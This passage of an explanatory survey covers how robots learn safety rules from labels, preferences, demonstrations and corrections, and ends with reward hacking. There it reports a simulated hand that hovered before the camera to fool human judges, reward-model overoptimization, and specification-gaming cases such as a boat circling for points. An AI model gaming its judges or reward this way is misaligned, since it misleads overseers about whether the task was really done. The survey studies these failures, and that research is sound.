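| Circle between two boundaries | −1.20 and 1.00 | −0.93 and 1.06 | 390 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
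| Reach goals while avoiding eight round hazards | Eight centres | 0.03 to 0.6 from the true centres | 49 | 4.9 | 24 |
| Run without exceeding a speed limit | 3.21 | 3.35 | 958 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

The learned formulas were much better than no rule, but with eight hazards the controller still committed five times as many violations as with the true formula. The last column may also make the method look better than it is, because during training that column counts violations of the learned formula.

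One learned hazard is centred 0.6 units from the real one. The hazards have a radius of 0.4, so a robot could drive through the middle of the real hazard without breaking the learned rule. On the running task, the learned formula set the speed limit too high but still classified every test run correctly, so no test run can have had a top speed between the learned limit and the real one. A perfect score on labelled runs therefore doesn't show that the learned limit is correct.

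An earlier version of the method, in Yifru and Baheri's *Joint Learning of Policy with Unknown Temporal Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), searched for the whole formula instead of filling in blanks. It used an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with random formulas, discards the worse half, and makes new ones by altering and recombining the rest. The task was to reach a goal on a grid before a deadline, and the program was not given the goal's location or the deadline. On a 6 × 6 grid, the share of unsafe runs fell from 73.2% in the first batch to 1.2% in the last. On a 10 × 10 grid, it fell from 91.4% to 11.1%. A run counted as safe only if it also reached the goal, so much of what the formula described was a goal rather than a constraint.

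The 2023 paper also offers a proof that the loop converges on the right formula and the best controller. The proof is weak support for the method because it scores formulas by the controller's reward, while the algorithm scores them mainly by how many labels they get right.

Yifru and Baheri state that in both papers a program, not a person, computed the label for each of the controller's runs from the true formula. The experiments therefore show that the method can approximately recover an existing formula from error-free labels. They don't test whether a formula can capture what people mean by a spill, or what happens when two people label the same run differently. Even with perfect labels, the running task took about 300 labelled runs to learn one number, and the eight hazards took about 850. The 2024 paper also acknowledges that the method doesn't guarantee a safe controller.

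### Weights on a fixed formula

Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, rely much less on data. Experts write the whole formula, including its limits, and people's choices determine only how to rank the runs that satisfy it. For example, drivers sometimes prefer to roll slowly past a stop sign, which is illegal, so a car that learned only from preferences might do the same.

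The method uses weighted STL, which Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta introduced in *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (2020). For "and", ordinary robustness takes the smaller of the two parts' scores. Weighted robustness, r, first multiplies each score by a positive weight:

r(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) = min(w₁ r(φ₁), w₂ r(φ₂))

"Or" takes the larger of the weighted scores. "Always" and "eventually" have a separate weight for each moment, so the weights can also make some parts of a run matter more than others. "Not" reverses the sign of the score, and a basic inequality keeps its ordinary score.

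Suppose the rule for the jar is "always stay at least 2 m from the child and never tilt the jar by more than 15 degrees". The table gives two scores for each of three carries, one with both weights set to 1 and one with a weight of 4 for clearance and 0.5 for tilt.

| Carry | Closest approach | Greatest tilt | Clearance margin | Tilt margin | Equal weights | Weights 4 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
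| A | 2.5 m | 5° | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | 4 m | 14° | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 1.5 m | 3° | −0.5 | 12 | −0.5 | −2 |

With equal weights, B scores higher than A. The second pair of weights reverses that, as someone who worries about spills might want. But C comes too close to the child, so its score is negative under any positive weights, while A and B always score above zero. A tiny weight on clearance only brings C's score closer to zero. The same is true of longer formulas, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign.

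Under ordinary robustness, changing metres to centimetres could change which carry scored higher. Weights have the same effect as a change of units, except that people's choices now determine the scale.

To find the weights, Karagulle and colleagues tried 1,000 random sets and kept the one that matched the most recorded choices. Their pilot study had two scenarios, a stop sign and a crosswalk with a pedestrian on it. In each scenario, eight people each compared 50 pairs of simulated drives, all of which obeyed the rules. For each person, the researchers repeatedly fitted the weights to 35 pairs and tested them on the other 15.

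They compared the results with those from the Bradley-Terry model and a standard classifier called a support vector machine. For one participant, they then tested whether each method would rank a legal drive past the stop sign above an illegal one.

| Method | Correct choices, stop sign | Correct choices, crosswalk | Legal drive preferred, after training on legal drives only | Legal drive preferred, after adding 50 legal–illegal pairs |
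|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted STL | 77.0% | 91.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Bradley-Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% | 40% | 87% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% | 31% | 100% |

The three methods were about equally good at predicting what people chose. The 100% for weighted STL follows from the mathematics. More surprisingly, the other two methods did worse than chance, even though one of their inputs was the ordinary robustness score, whose sign shows whether a drive is legal. They were trained only on legal drives, so they could not learn that the sign mattered.

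A designer could get the same guarantee more simply by discarding every illegal drive and ranking the rest with the Bradley-Terry model. Karagulle and colleagues prefer weights because existing software can plan a drive directly from a weighted formula.

They also report that even 50 comparisons could be overwhelming. *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that chose each question based on how informative the answer was likely to be. In a driving simulator, the learned weights matched 94% of people's answers during training and 79% of their answers to new questions.

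### The best weights and what they can't fix

Trying weights at random may miss the best ones. A systematic search is hard because the operators in a formula are nested, so the program has to multiply unknown weights by each other. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) removes the multiplication in two steps.

The program first prunes the formula. If "or" joins parts that score −3 and 2, the second part determines the result for any positive weights, so the program can drop the first. Repeating this through the whole formula leaves only parts whose scores have the same sign as the total.

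The second step is to take logarithms, which turn products into sums:

log(w₁ × w₂ × 2) = log w₁ + log w₂ + log 2

A larger number also has a larger logarithm, so the ranking stays the same. Logarithms only exist for positive numbers, so the pruning has to come first. For a run that breaks the rule, all the remaining scores are negative, so the program uses their absolute values and reverses the comparisons. The result is a mixed-integer linear program. Given enough time, standard software can find a solution that gets as many of the recorded choices right as possible, and prove that no other solution gets more right.

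In the first experiment, a simulated robot had to visit one of two regions and then a third while avoiding a square in the middle. The researchers made three sets of choices between the routes in five pairs: an original set, a copy with one choice reversed, and a copy with all five reversed. Each set led to a different route. The method therefore responds to small changes in preferences, but the experiment doesn't show whether a person would recognise the resulting route as the one they wanted.

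The second experiment used Formula 1 races at Monza. The formula had five clauses, about starting position, laps completed, lap times, pit stops and the gap to the car ahead. The program learned weights from the finishing orders in 2021, 2022 and 2024, then ranked the cars in the 2025 race. The table gives the percentage of pairs of cars ranked in the right order, with the average for random search in brackets.

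| Formula | Cars | Earlier races | 2025 race |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five clauses | Finishers only | 92.9% (86.7%) | 81.7% (82.5%) |
| All five clauses | All cars | 85.3% (81.2%) | 85.3% (78.8%) |
| Without lap times | Finishers only | 93.9% (86.7%) | 81.7% (82.5%) |
| Without lap times | All cars | 90.2% (81.3%) | 64.7% (78.9%) |

The new method always fitted the earlier races better, but it predicted the 2025 race better in only one case out of four. In the last row it did much worse, because it had fitted the weights too closely to the old races. The researchers also stopped the solver after four hours, so even the fit to the old races may not be optimal. The guarantee about violations made little difference here because the limits were very loose. For example, one clause required a starting position of 20th or better, which every car on a 20-car grid meets.

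Experts still have to write the formula, which Karagulle and colleagues name as the main limitation. Weights can't move a limit, because the formula's score at the limit is zero, and zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. If the clearance limit is 2 m, a carry with 1.9 m of clearance counts as a violation even if people find it harmless. Weights also can't add a missing clause, such as one against jerking a jar while holding it level. Yifru and Baheri's loop can move the limit, but then the guarantee depends on having learned the right limit.

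Karagulle and colleagues hope that language models will translate ordinary sentences into STL. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), which covers a robot that plans from translated instructions, notes that the plan is correct only relative to the translation. Somebody has to inspect the translation to check whether it expresses what the user wanted.

### Can people check a formula?

Researchers often say temporal logic has the advantage that people can read it, unlike the millions of numbers in a neural network. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim. Three of the papers cited supporting research, and none had tested it on anyone but their own authors.

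Siu and colleagues tested it on 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The participants saw maps of a simple game of capture the flag. The blue player had to reach a flag and bring it home while keeping away from red players, who never moved. With each map came an STL rule that limited where blue could go and when. The participants had to choose among three answers:

- The rule is valid, because every route that satisfies it wins the game.
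- The rule is invalid, because no route can satisfy it.
- The rule is invalid, because some route satisfies it and still loses.

Each person first practised with feedback, then judged 30 rules and earned extra money for every correct answer. Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%, but half of the rules were valid, so answering "valid" every time would give about 50%.

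The participants tended to approve rules, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about ones that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning route and stopped when they found it. A reviewer could easily make the same mistake with the jar formula from ManiGuard. They might imagine a normal carry, see that the formula handles it correctly, and never think of a robot that closes the jar, opens it again and walks off.

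Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.28), and scores varied widely among the familiar participants. They were also very confident, and equally so when they were wrong. Thirteen people is a small group, and experts in formal methods usually write formulas or build tools for them, which may not prepare them well for finding faults.

Unfamiliar symbols don't seem to have been the main problem. Siu and colleagues showed people rules as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. People preferred the English, but accuracy didn't differ significantly among the three formats. Formula length made no significant difference either, although all the rules were short (17 to 49 symbols).

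People seem to do better when they only have to judge one run. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study by Greenman and colleagues, in which students and researchers who already knew temporal logic decided whether a run satisfied a formula. These participants were more accurate, though they too had more trouble with runs that broke the rule. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one offered two answers instead of three and tested only trained people. Still, one run is plausibly easier to judge than all the runs a formula allows.

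### Practice at breaking the rule

If people approve a rule after finding one route that works, making them search for routes that don't might help. In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this with 55 people and a similar game. Participants in two of the three groups had to draw three winning routes that obeyed the rule before answering "valid", or one losing route that obeyed it before answering "invalid". In one of these groups, a monitor checked whether the routes obeyed the rule. The third group answered without drawing routes.

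The groups that drew routes scored 66% without the monitor and 67% with it, and the third group scored 62%. There were only two possible answers this time, so guessing would score 50%. The differences weren't statistically significant, but the comparison included only 45 people and could easily have missed a gain of a few points. The scoring may also have hidden some of the benefit, because participants who couldn't satisfy the monitor after three attempts could give up and guess, and the researchers counted every such guess as wrong.

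Both experiments used an artificial game that was new to the participants, so the percentages are weak evidence of how an engineer would do after weeks with a familiar system. But Siu and colleagues note that their rules were simpler than those for almost any real mobile robot.

These results make a second reader's approval of a hand-written formula weaker evidence than it sounds, but the author at least knows what the formula was supposed to mean. A learned formula has no author, so reading it is one of the few ways to find out what was learned from the data, and people seem to be bad at that.

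Learned weights make formulas even harder to read. In the jar example, tilt had more influence after its weight fell to 0.5, because "and" takes the smaller score. Under "not", a larger weight can have more influence. The 2024 paper by Karagulle and colleagues warns that this makes the sizes of weights hard to interpret, although the 2025 paper says that each weight directly measures importance.

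Even if people can't read it, a formula still has an advantage over a neural network. A program can use the formula to search for odd-looking runs that satisfy every clause, and a person can then judge them. The program can also identify the clause that decided a case, which is how Helou and colleagues found faults in their rulebook.

### Judging runs instead of formulas

Siu and colleagues recommend showing people examples of what a formula allows, and having them choose between several formulas instead of approving one. Roy and Huang (2026) go further in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, where the user never has to read a formula. A program lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the labels so far. It picks two that classify some run differently, asks the user to judge that run, and discards every formula that doesn't match the answer.

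In their example, a robot has to deliver each object before it picks up another. At one point, the program's best candidate formula only requires a delivery at some time after every pickup. Another candidate also forbids a second pickup in between. The program generates a run with two pickups followed by one delivery, which the first formula accepts and the second rejects. The user labels the run unacceptable, which rules out the first formula. The user can also give a hint in ordinary language, such as "the object should be delivered after a pickup". With that hint, the program found the right formula after 16 labels instead of 20.

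Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas. When the program compared all the rival formulas, it found every target and needed an average of fewer than seven labels beyond the first ten, even though there were sometimes millions of candidates. Yifru and Baheri's loop needed hundreds of labels, partly because its runs came from whatever the controller happened to do. But the tasks are too different to compare fairly, since Roy and Huang's formulas describe events that either happen or don't, with no numerical limits to estimate.

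Their user was simulated too. Some of its hints were wrong, but the program still always found the right formula when it used hints only to decide which candidates to compare first. The labels were always right. One wrong label would remove the right formula from the list, and the program as described has no way to bring it back. Real people could well give wrong labels, since Waymo's remote assistant gave a wrong answer about a school bus with its stop arms out.

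Someone also has to tell the program which events to build formulas from. A robot can easily record "pickup" and "deliver". To learn a rule about sauce this way, the program would need an existing way to detect, at every step, whether sauce had spilled.

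## Inferring forbidden states from demonstrations

Labels mark which runs are unacceptable, but demonstrations usually include only acceptable runs, because few people will make a mistake on purpose to teach a robot. A program can still learn what is forbidden from the options the demonstrators avoided. If someone with a known goal keeps taking a long route when a shorter one is open, something on the shorter route is probably forbidden.

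Suppose the straight route from the counter to the kitchen table is 2 m long and crosses a rug, and a detour is 4 m long. The goal is to walk as little as possible, so the two routes have rewards of −2 and −4. Someone carries the jar to the table five times and takes the detour every time.

In 2018, Chou, Berenson and Ozay built a method on this reasoning. It searches for trajectories that would have earned more reward than the demonstration and treats each one as breaking some rule. Many possible rules usually fit these results. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank the candidate rules by how probable each one makes the demonstrations.

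### Forbidding the better route

Their model of the demonstrator extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two options to every possible trajectory. A trajectory ξ with reward R(ξ) has probability e^R(ξ) / Z, where Z is the sum of e^R over all the trajectories the person could have taken. A constraint C removes some of these, which leaves a smaller sum, Z(C). The probability of N independent demonstrations is then

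P(D | C) = e^(R(ξ₁) + … + R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)^N

if C permits all of them, and zero if it forbids even one. The top of the fraction is the same for every constraint that permits the demonstrations, so the best constraint is the one with the smallest Z(C). In other words, it rules out the trajectories that people were most likely to take, without ruling out any that they did take. If all the candidate constraints were equally plausible beforehand, Bayes' rule makes this one the most probable.

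In the kitchen, e⁻² is about 0.135 and e⁻⁴ about 0.018. With no constraint, a person would take the detour with probability 0.018 / (0.135 + 0.018), or about 0.12, and would take it five times in a row with probability of about 0.00002. If the rug is forbidden, only the detour is left, and the probability of the five demonstrations rises to 1.

But the same is true of anything else found only on the direct route. Suppose that route crosses a loose floorboard, then the rug, then the patch of floor in front of the child's chair. Forbidding any one of these, or all three, raises the probability to 1. More trips from the counter to the table won't show which are forbidden, but a different trip might. If the same person steps on the floorboard on the way to the fridge, the floorboard can't be forbidden.

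A program also can't just pick whichever set of constraints has the highest likelihood, because forbidding everything that nobody did would always win. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one small constraint at a time. Each is a ban on a single state, a single action or a single feature, such as being on any rug. The algorithm is greedy, meaning that it takes the best next step without looking further ahead:

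1. Predict which trajectories people would take under the constraints found so far.
2. Work out what share of those trajectories each remaining candidate would rule out.
3. Forbid the candidate with the largest share, skipping any that a demonstration breaks.
4. Stop when another constraint would barely improve the match between predictions and demonstrations.

If the kitchen also has a 3 m route past the stove, the model predicts that people will take the 2 m route 67% of the time, the 3 m route 24% and the longest route 9%. The program first forbids something on the 2 m route. The predicted share of the 3 m route then rises to 73%, so the program forbids something there too, leaving only the demonstrated route.

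Finding the best combination of constraints is NP-hard, but choosing them greedily rules out at least 63% as much probability as the best combination of the same size, and at least 75% when there are two constraints. These bounds cover only how well the constraints explain people's behaviour, and constraints that explain it well can still be wrong.

Scobee and Sastry tried the algorithm on a simulated 9 × 9 grid with 100 demonstrations. It correctly found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right and the move would have been rare even if allowed. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold for adding constraints, it matched the demonstrations closely but added many false constraints.

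They also tested it on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, which they divided into one-foot squares. The program detected an obstacle in the middle, but it marked only some of the obstacle's squares and also marked three clear squares. The marked squares were enough to make the rest of the obstacle an unlikely place to walk on that trip, but a robot with a different start and destination might still plan a path through the unmarked part.

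### What the demonstrators have to be like

Inferring forbidden states from demonstrations requires a known reward. Without one, someone who walks around a rug may be avoiding it or may prefer the view from the window. Scobee and Sastry got their reward from recordings of people crossing the same floor without the obstacle, so they could attribute any later change in behavior to the obstacle. Such recordings aren't available when the hazard has always been there.

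*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls the problem "ill-posed" even when the reward is known, because different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well. The usual remedy is to prefer the smallest constraint that explains them. This is a sensible way to avoid inventing rules, but it is an odd default for safety, since anything the demonstrations give no reason to forbid stays permitted. Shah's whitelist has the opposite default. A person carrying jars to the table has no reason to walk behind the stove, so no number of those trips will show whether it is dangerous there. Demonstrations can identify a forbidden state only if it lies on a route people would otherwise want to take, and if other demonstrations show that the states around it are allowed.

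The demonstrators also have to be fairly good at the task. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, quantify this requirement with a parameter, δ. If δ is 0.1, a demonstration must earn at least 90% of the reward of the best permitted trajectory. Their program then flags another trajectory as possibly breaking a rule only if 90% of that trajectory's reward is at least equal to the demonstrator's. The user chooses δ based on how much they trust the demonstrators.

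The hardest condition to meet is that no demonstration breaks the rule. If 49 people walk around the rug and one walks across it, forbidding the rug has a likelihood of zero, and Scobee and Sastry's program can't learn that rule. They mention relaxing this condition in later work. Five of the six vehicles that passed the stopped school bus in Austin had human drivers, so the condition is hard to meet on real roads.

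### Constraints as neural networks

A robot arm has a continuous range of positions, so its forbidden states can't be listed one by one like squares on a grid. Later methods, called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, train a neural network to estimate the probability that an action is permitted in a given state. A controller first learns to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint. The network then lowers its estimates for places where the controller goes but the demonstrators don't, and the two steps repeat.

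Methods for inferring constraints from demonstrations are hard to test on recordings of people because nobody knows exactly which rules the people were following. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore chose the rules themselves, trained controllers to obey them, and used those controllers as the demonstrators. Five of the benchmark's seven tasks involve simulated robots that must not go past a certain point. The other two involve driving among cars recorded on German highways.

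The table compares three of the methods they tested. One subtracts a learned penalty from the reward, and another learns a single constraint by maximum likelihood. The third, which Liu and colleagues introduced, learns a range of plausible constraints, which makes it more cautious. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that broke the true rule, then the average reward earned before any violation.

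| Task | True rule | Penalty | Single constraint | Range of constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | Position at least −3 | 0%; 3,480 | 40%; 3,020 | 0%; 3,810 |
| Ant | Position at least −3 | 0%; 7,210 | 0%; 8,550 | 2%; 13,700 |
| Pendulum | Position at least −0.015 | 100%; 0.85 | 73%; 1.02 | 39%; 6.64 |
| Walker | Position at least −3 | 0%; 28 | 19%; 127 | 7%; 93 |
| Swimmer | Position at most 0.5 | 42%; 578 | 88%; 64 | 59%; 191 |
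| Highway, speed | At most 40 m/s | 14%; −19.3 | 31%; 1.0 | 24%; −0.9 |
| Highway, distance | At least 20 m | 19%; −17.0 | 41%; 2.2 | 31%; 4.6 |

These are poor results for rules that a person could write in one line. Even the more cautious constraint learner came too close to another car in 31% of runs, and 20 m is less than half the gap RSS requires at 30 m/s under the more generous of the two braking assumptions. Learning a rule from demonstrations makes sense only when nobody can write it down, and the benchmark has no such rules.

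Liu and colleagues also added demonstrations that broke the rule, in proportions of 20%, 50% and 80%. On the half-cheetah task, violations rose significantly as the proportion grew. The single-constraint method was the most robust, but it also got much worse at 80%. So these methods, unlike the original algorithm, can tolerate some bad demonstrations, but they become less safe.

Peng and Billard think that part of the problem is the training step. The controller and the demonstrators often visit the same safe states, so the network gets contradictory training signals about them and may forbid states that demonstrators used. Their own program treats every demonstrated state as permitted. It marks a state as forbidden only if a suspiciously successful trajectory goes there and the state is far enough from all the demonstrations. In one test, a robot arm learned to keep away from some cups and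 not to pass over them. But although the method was meant to learn the boundary, the user still has to pick the "far enough" distance by hand, which Peng and Billard admit can be tricky. At a distance of zero, the program would forbid nearly every state that nobody had demonstrated.

### A constraint or a penalty

A program could instead explain the detour as a way to avoid a penalty for stepping on the rug. That would be simpler, since programs that learn rewards from demonstrations already exist. Liu and colleagues also write in their survey that learning a single combined reward makes training more stable.

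The benchmark doesn't clearly favour either approach. In the table, the penalty method had or tied for the fewest violations on six of the seven tasks, but the method with a range of constraints earned more reward on every task except the swimmer. On the highway, the penalty method's rewards were so low that its better safety record matters little. This method is also only one way of learning a penalty, so the comparison is weak evidence about penalties in general.

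The stronger argument for constraints is that they still apply when the situation changes. The survey illustrates this with two routes much like those in the kitchen. If the demonstrator always takes the best-scoring route, a penalty of 2.5 for the rug explains the detour, because the direct route then scores −4.5 and the detour −4. In another kitchen, where the detour is 5 m long, the direct route still scores −4.5 but the detour scores −5, so a robot that had learned the penalty would walk over the rug, while one that had learned a constraint would still go around.

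Whether crossing the rug should carry a penalty or be forbidden by a constraint depends on why people avoided it. If they only wanted to keep it clean, crossing it to save a long walk might be fine, and in a kitchen with no way around it, a constraint would stop the robot from delivering anything. If a child is asleep on the rug, a penalty is dangerous. We can't tell from the demonstrations which reason applies. The two approaches also become more alike under Scobee and Sastry's model, where people sometimes take the worse route. If nobody in the demonstrations crosses the rug, a larger penalty always fits the data better, and an infinite penalty is equivalent to a constraint.

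### Sorting the demonstrations

If people label which demonstrations are bad, the program doesn't have to treat every demonstration as safe. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) have people sort demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. Each pair of demonstrations from different groups then counts as a comparison, so three groups of 60 yield 10,800 comparisons without anyone judging the pairs one by one.

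The ordinary Bradley-Terry model treats "good beats bad" and "bad beats very bad" alike, although hitting a pedestrian is far worse than brushing a branch. Papadimitriou and Brown subtract a margin, m, from the better trajectory's score:

P(A over B) = e^(r(A) − m) / (e^(r(A) − m) + e^r(B))

With a margin of 2, A's score has to exceed B's by 3 instead of 1 to give a 73% chance that people prefer A, so the program learns a heavier penalty for whatever made B worse.

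For each feature, the program stores whether the feature is a constraint and a weight for how bad it is to violate. It changes one of these at random, keeps the change if the sorted groups become more probable, and sometimes keeps it even if they don't. After many rounds, the settings it has tried show which constraints are plausible and how uncertain each one is. It never has to retrain a controller, which made it six to seven times faster than an earlier method called ICL.

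The new method was also much more accurate than ICL. In one task, a simulated robot had to stay behind an invisible line 8 units from its starting point. The new method's typical error was about 0.3 units, compared with about 8 for ICL, which put the line near the start. But the new method had 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations, correctly labeled, while ICL had 200 that were all treated as good even though some crossed the line. Much of the improvement may come from having the bad demonstrations labeled.

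Trained controllers produced the demonstrations in these experiments, and the hints used to set the margins came from the true rewards, so no people took part. The learned constraints are also soft, in that each violation incurs a fixed penalty, so a robot could still violate one if the reward outweighed the penalty.

### Corrections without a size

*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lets people correct a robot while it moves, by pressing a key or pushing its arm, instead of sorting runs after they end. The program uses the direction of the push but ignores its strength, since people often push too hard or too gently.

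The constraint is a weighted sum of features that must stay at or below zero, and the program has to find the weights. It starts with a wide range of possible values for each weight. When someone corrects the robot, the program assumes that the robot is still safe at that moment and that the correction leads towards a better balance between finishing the task and avoiding danger. It rules out every set of weights that contradicts either assumption, then picks new weights near the centre of those that remain. With r weights, each correction provably removes at least 1/r of the remaining possibilities by volume, so learning two weights takes far fewer corrections than learning twenty.

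If none of the sets of weights is right, the program's choices drift towards the edge of its starting range, and it reports that it can't represent the rule. Few methods for learning constraints give this warning. Xie and colleagues tested the warning on a range that was too narrow, but not on a missing feature, which seems the more likely mistake in a kitchen.

Fifteen people tried the method in two simulated games, steering a drone through a gate and a robot hand through a slot. They succeeded in 89% of trials in each game, and successful trials averaged about 16 corrections. They then taught a real arm to pour water into a sink while moving past it, succeeding in 84% of trials with about seven corrections. A trial counted as a success if more than 50 g of water ended up in the sink, whatever happened to the rest. The learned constraint covered only the position and tilt of the arm, because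 a constraint on the water itself was too hard to define.

Most failures came from people pushing the wrong way. A wrong push can permanently rule out the right weights, just as a wrong label can in Roy and Huang's method. People may also teach only part of a rule. In the drone game, all the targets were higher than the gate, so people mostly corrected the drone near the top edge, and it learned only that edge. Xie and colleagues say that the drone would fail if it had to reach a target below the gate.

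### Learning the task and writing the safety rule

Another approach is to learn only the task from demonstrations and have a person write the safety rule. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an underwater robot that has to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order. The person might require the robot to leave any coral reef within one step. In temporal logic, this rule is G (coral → X ¬coral), where X means "at the next step".

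The program learns the task as an automaton, a diagram of stages joined by arrows. Each arrow stands for something the robot observes, such as reaching the wreck, and has a probability based on how often demonstrators followed it. The robot's current stage can record that it has already reached the wreck, which a rule about single states can't do.

The program builds the automaton by combining all the demonstrations into one branching tree and then merging stages that look alike. Merging lets the automaton accept runs beyond the recorded ones, some of which may be unsafe. If the program merged "just entered coral" with "in open water", the automaton would accept a run that stays in coral for two steps, although no demonstrator did that.

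Watanabe and colleagues prevent this by turning the safety rule into its own automaton and labelling every stage of the tree with the corresponding stage of the rule. The program may merge two stages only if their labels match. Every path through the learned automaton then has a matching path through the safety automaton, so none can break the rule. A simpler method is to learn without the rule and delete the unsafe paths afterwards. This is equally safe, but it changes the probabilities of the remaining paths, which no longer reflect the demonstrators' preferences.

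In a test with 1,000 simulated demonstrations, the program recovered the correct diagram, with probabilities within 0.02 of the true ones. The simulated demonstrators preferred to visit the wreck first. When the researchers moved the fish into the robot's path, the robot visited the fish first and then the wreck, which still completed the task.

The robot uses the automaton to plan, treating its surroundings as an opponent in a game and looking for a strategy that completes the task whatever the opponent does. Any strategy it finds will provably complete the learned task without breaking the written rule, as long as the real surroundings change only in ways the model allows.

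With this division of labour, a shortage of demonstrations can't make the learned task break the written rule. If the program learns the wrong task, the robot will do the wrong thing but still won't stay in the coral. The proof requires that no demonstration breaks the rule, which a program can check in advance because the rule is already written down. The robot must also be able to recognise coral. The guarantee covers only hazards that someone has written a rule about, so if nobody has written one to protect the fragile wreck, the robot could bump into it.

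## Learning from compared video clips, and the robot hand that fooled its judges

Demonstrations only help when somebody can do the task. Nobody can show a simulated one-legged robot how to do a backflip, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and pick the one that looks more like one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used such choices to train simulated robots without a formula for the goal.

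Their method runs three processes at once:

1. The controller practises in a simulator. Reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn higher scores from a second network, the reward predictor.
2. A program cuts clips of one to two seconds from these runs and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, marks them as equally good, or skips the pair.
3. The reward predictor learns from all the answers so far, using the Bradley-Terry model.

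Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The robot practised for the equivalent of 70 hours. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which worked, but they found the resulting backflip less elegant. They judged the backflip clips themselves, so the 900 comparisons aren't a test of what untrained people can teach.

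Contractors judged the clips for eight standard robot tasks, with only a sentence or two of instructions. With 700 comparisons per task, the controllers did nearly as well as ones trained on the true score. Video games were harder. In Q*bert, the controller never got past the first level even with 5,500 comparisons, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

### A hand in front of the camera

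In another task, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. The people comparing clips couldn't judge depth well, so they rewarded the hovering.

The reward predictor may have worked perfectly here, because it was meant to predict which clips people would choose, and people chose the wrong ones. The hand didn't need to be trying to deceive them either. If it hovered in the right place by chance and people preferred that clip, training would make it hover there more often.

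OpenAI doesn't explain how its researchers noticed the problem. The learned score couldn't have revealed it, because a convincing imitation scores as well as a real grasp. Presumably someone looked more closely at the scene or checked the hand's position in the simulator. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. More comparisons of videos without the lines would probably have made the error worse.

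### When one mistake is enough

A learned judge can also make mistakes that people wouldn't, and optimisation makes these mistakes matter more than their average rate suggests. Suppose a program generates 1,000 ways to carry the jar across the kitchen, and 100 of them are unsafe. A learned judge that accepts all 900 safe carries and wrongly accepts one of the 100 unsafe ones is right 99.9% of the time.

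An optimiser chooses the carry with the highest score. If the one unsafe carry among the 901 accepted is the fastest, and speed earns reward, the robot will use it on every trip. A robot that chose among them at random would use it about once in 900 trips.

A wider search makes it more likely that at least one unsafe carry will get past the judge, even though the judge's accuracy stays the same. If each unsafe carry has an independent 1% chance of getting past, the chance that at least one does is 63% for 100 unsafe carries and over 99.99% for 1,000.

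Something similar happens when the judge gives scores instead of verdicts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a learned score that equals the true score plus a random error. If both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, then

average true score = learned score × V_true / (V_true + V_error)

where V is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, behaviours with a learned score of 4 have an average true score of only 2. The optimiser has selected partly for quality and partly for lucky errors.

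Under this formula, a higher learned score still means a higher true score on average. The experiments that Gao and colleagues ran on language models went worse than that. A large model stood in for people, and smaller models learned to predict its choices. When a program generated many answers and kept the one that a small model scored highest, the true score, R, followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

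Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The true score rises until d reaches α/(2β), then falls, losing all its improvement by α/β. Simple random errors can't explain the fall, so the small models must also have made larger or more systematic errors on the answers that scored highest.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise it by only about 41%. They recommend letting a system move further from its original behaviour only as the data grow.

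### Gaps in written rules

Optimisers exploit hand-written rules too. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues collected about 60 examples in *Specification gaming* (2020). In one, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In a racing game, a boat earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, so it went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

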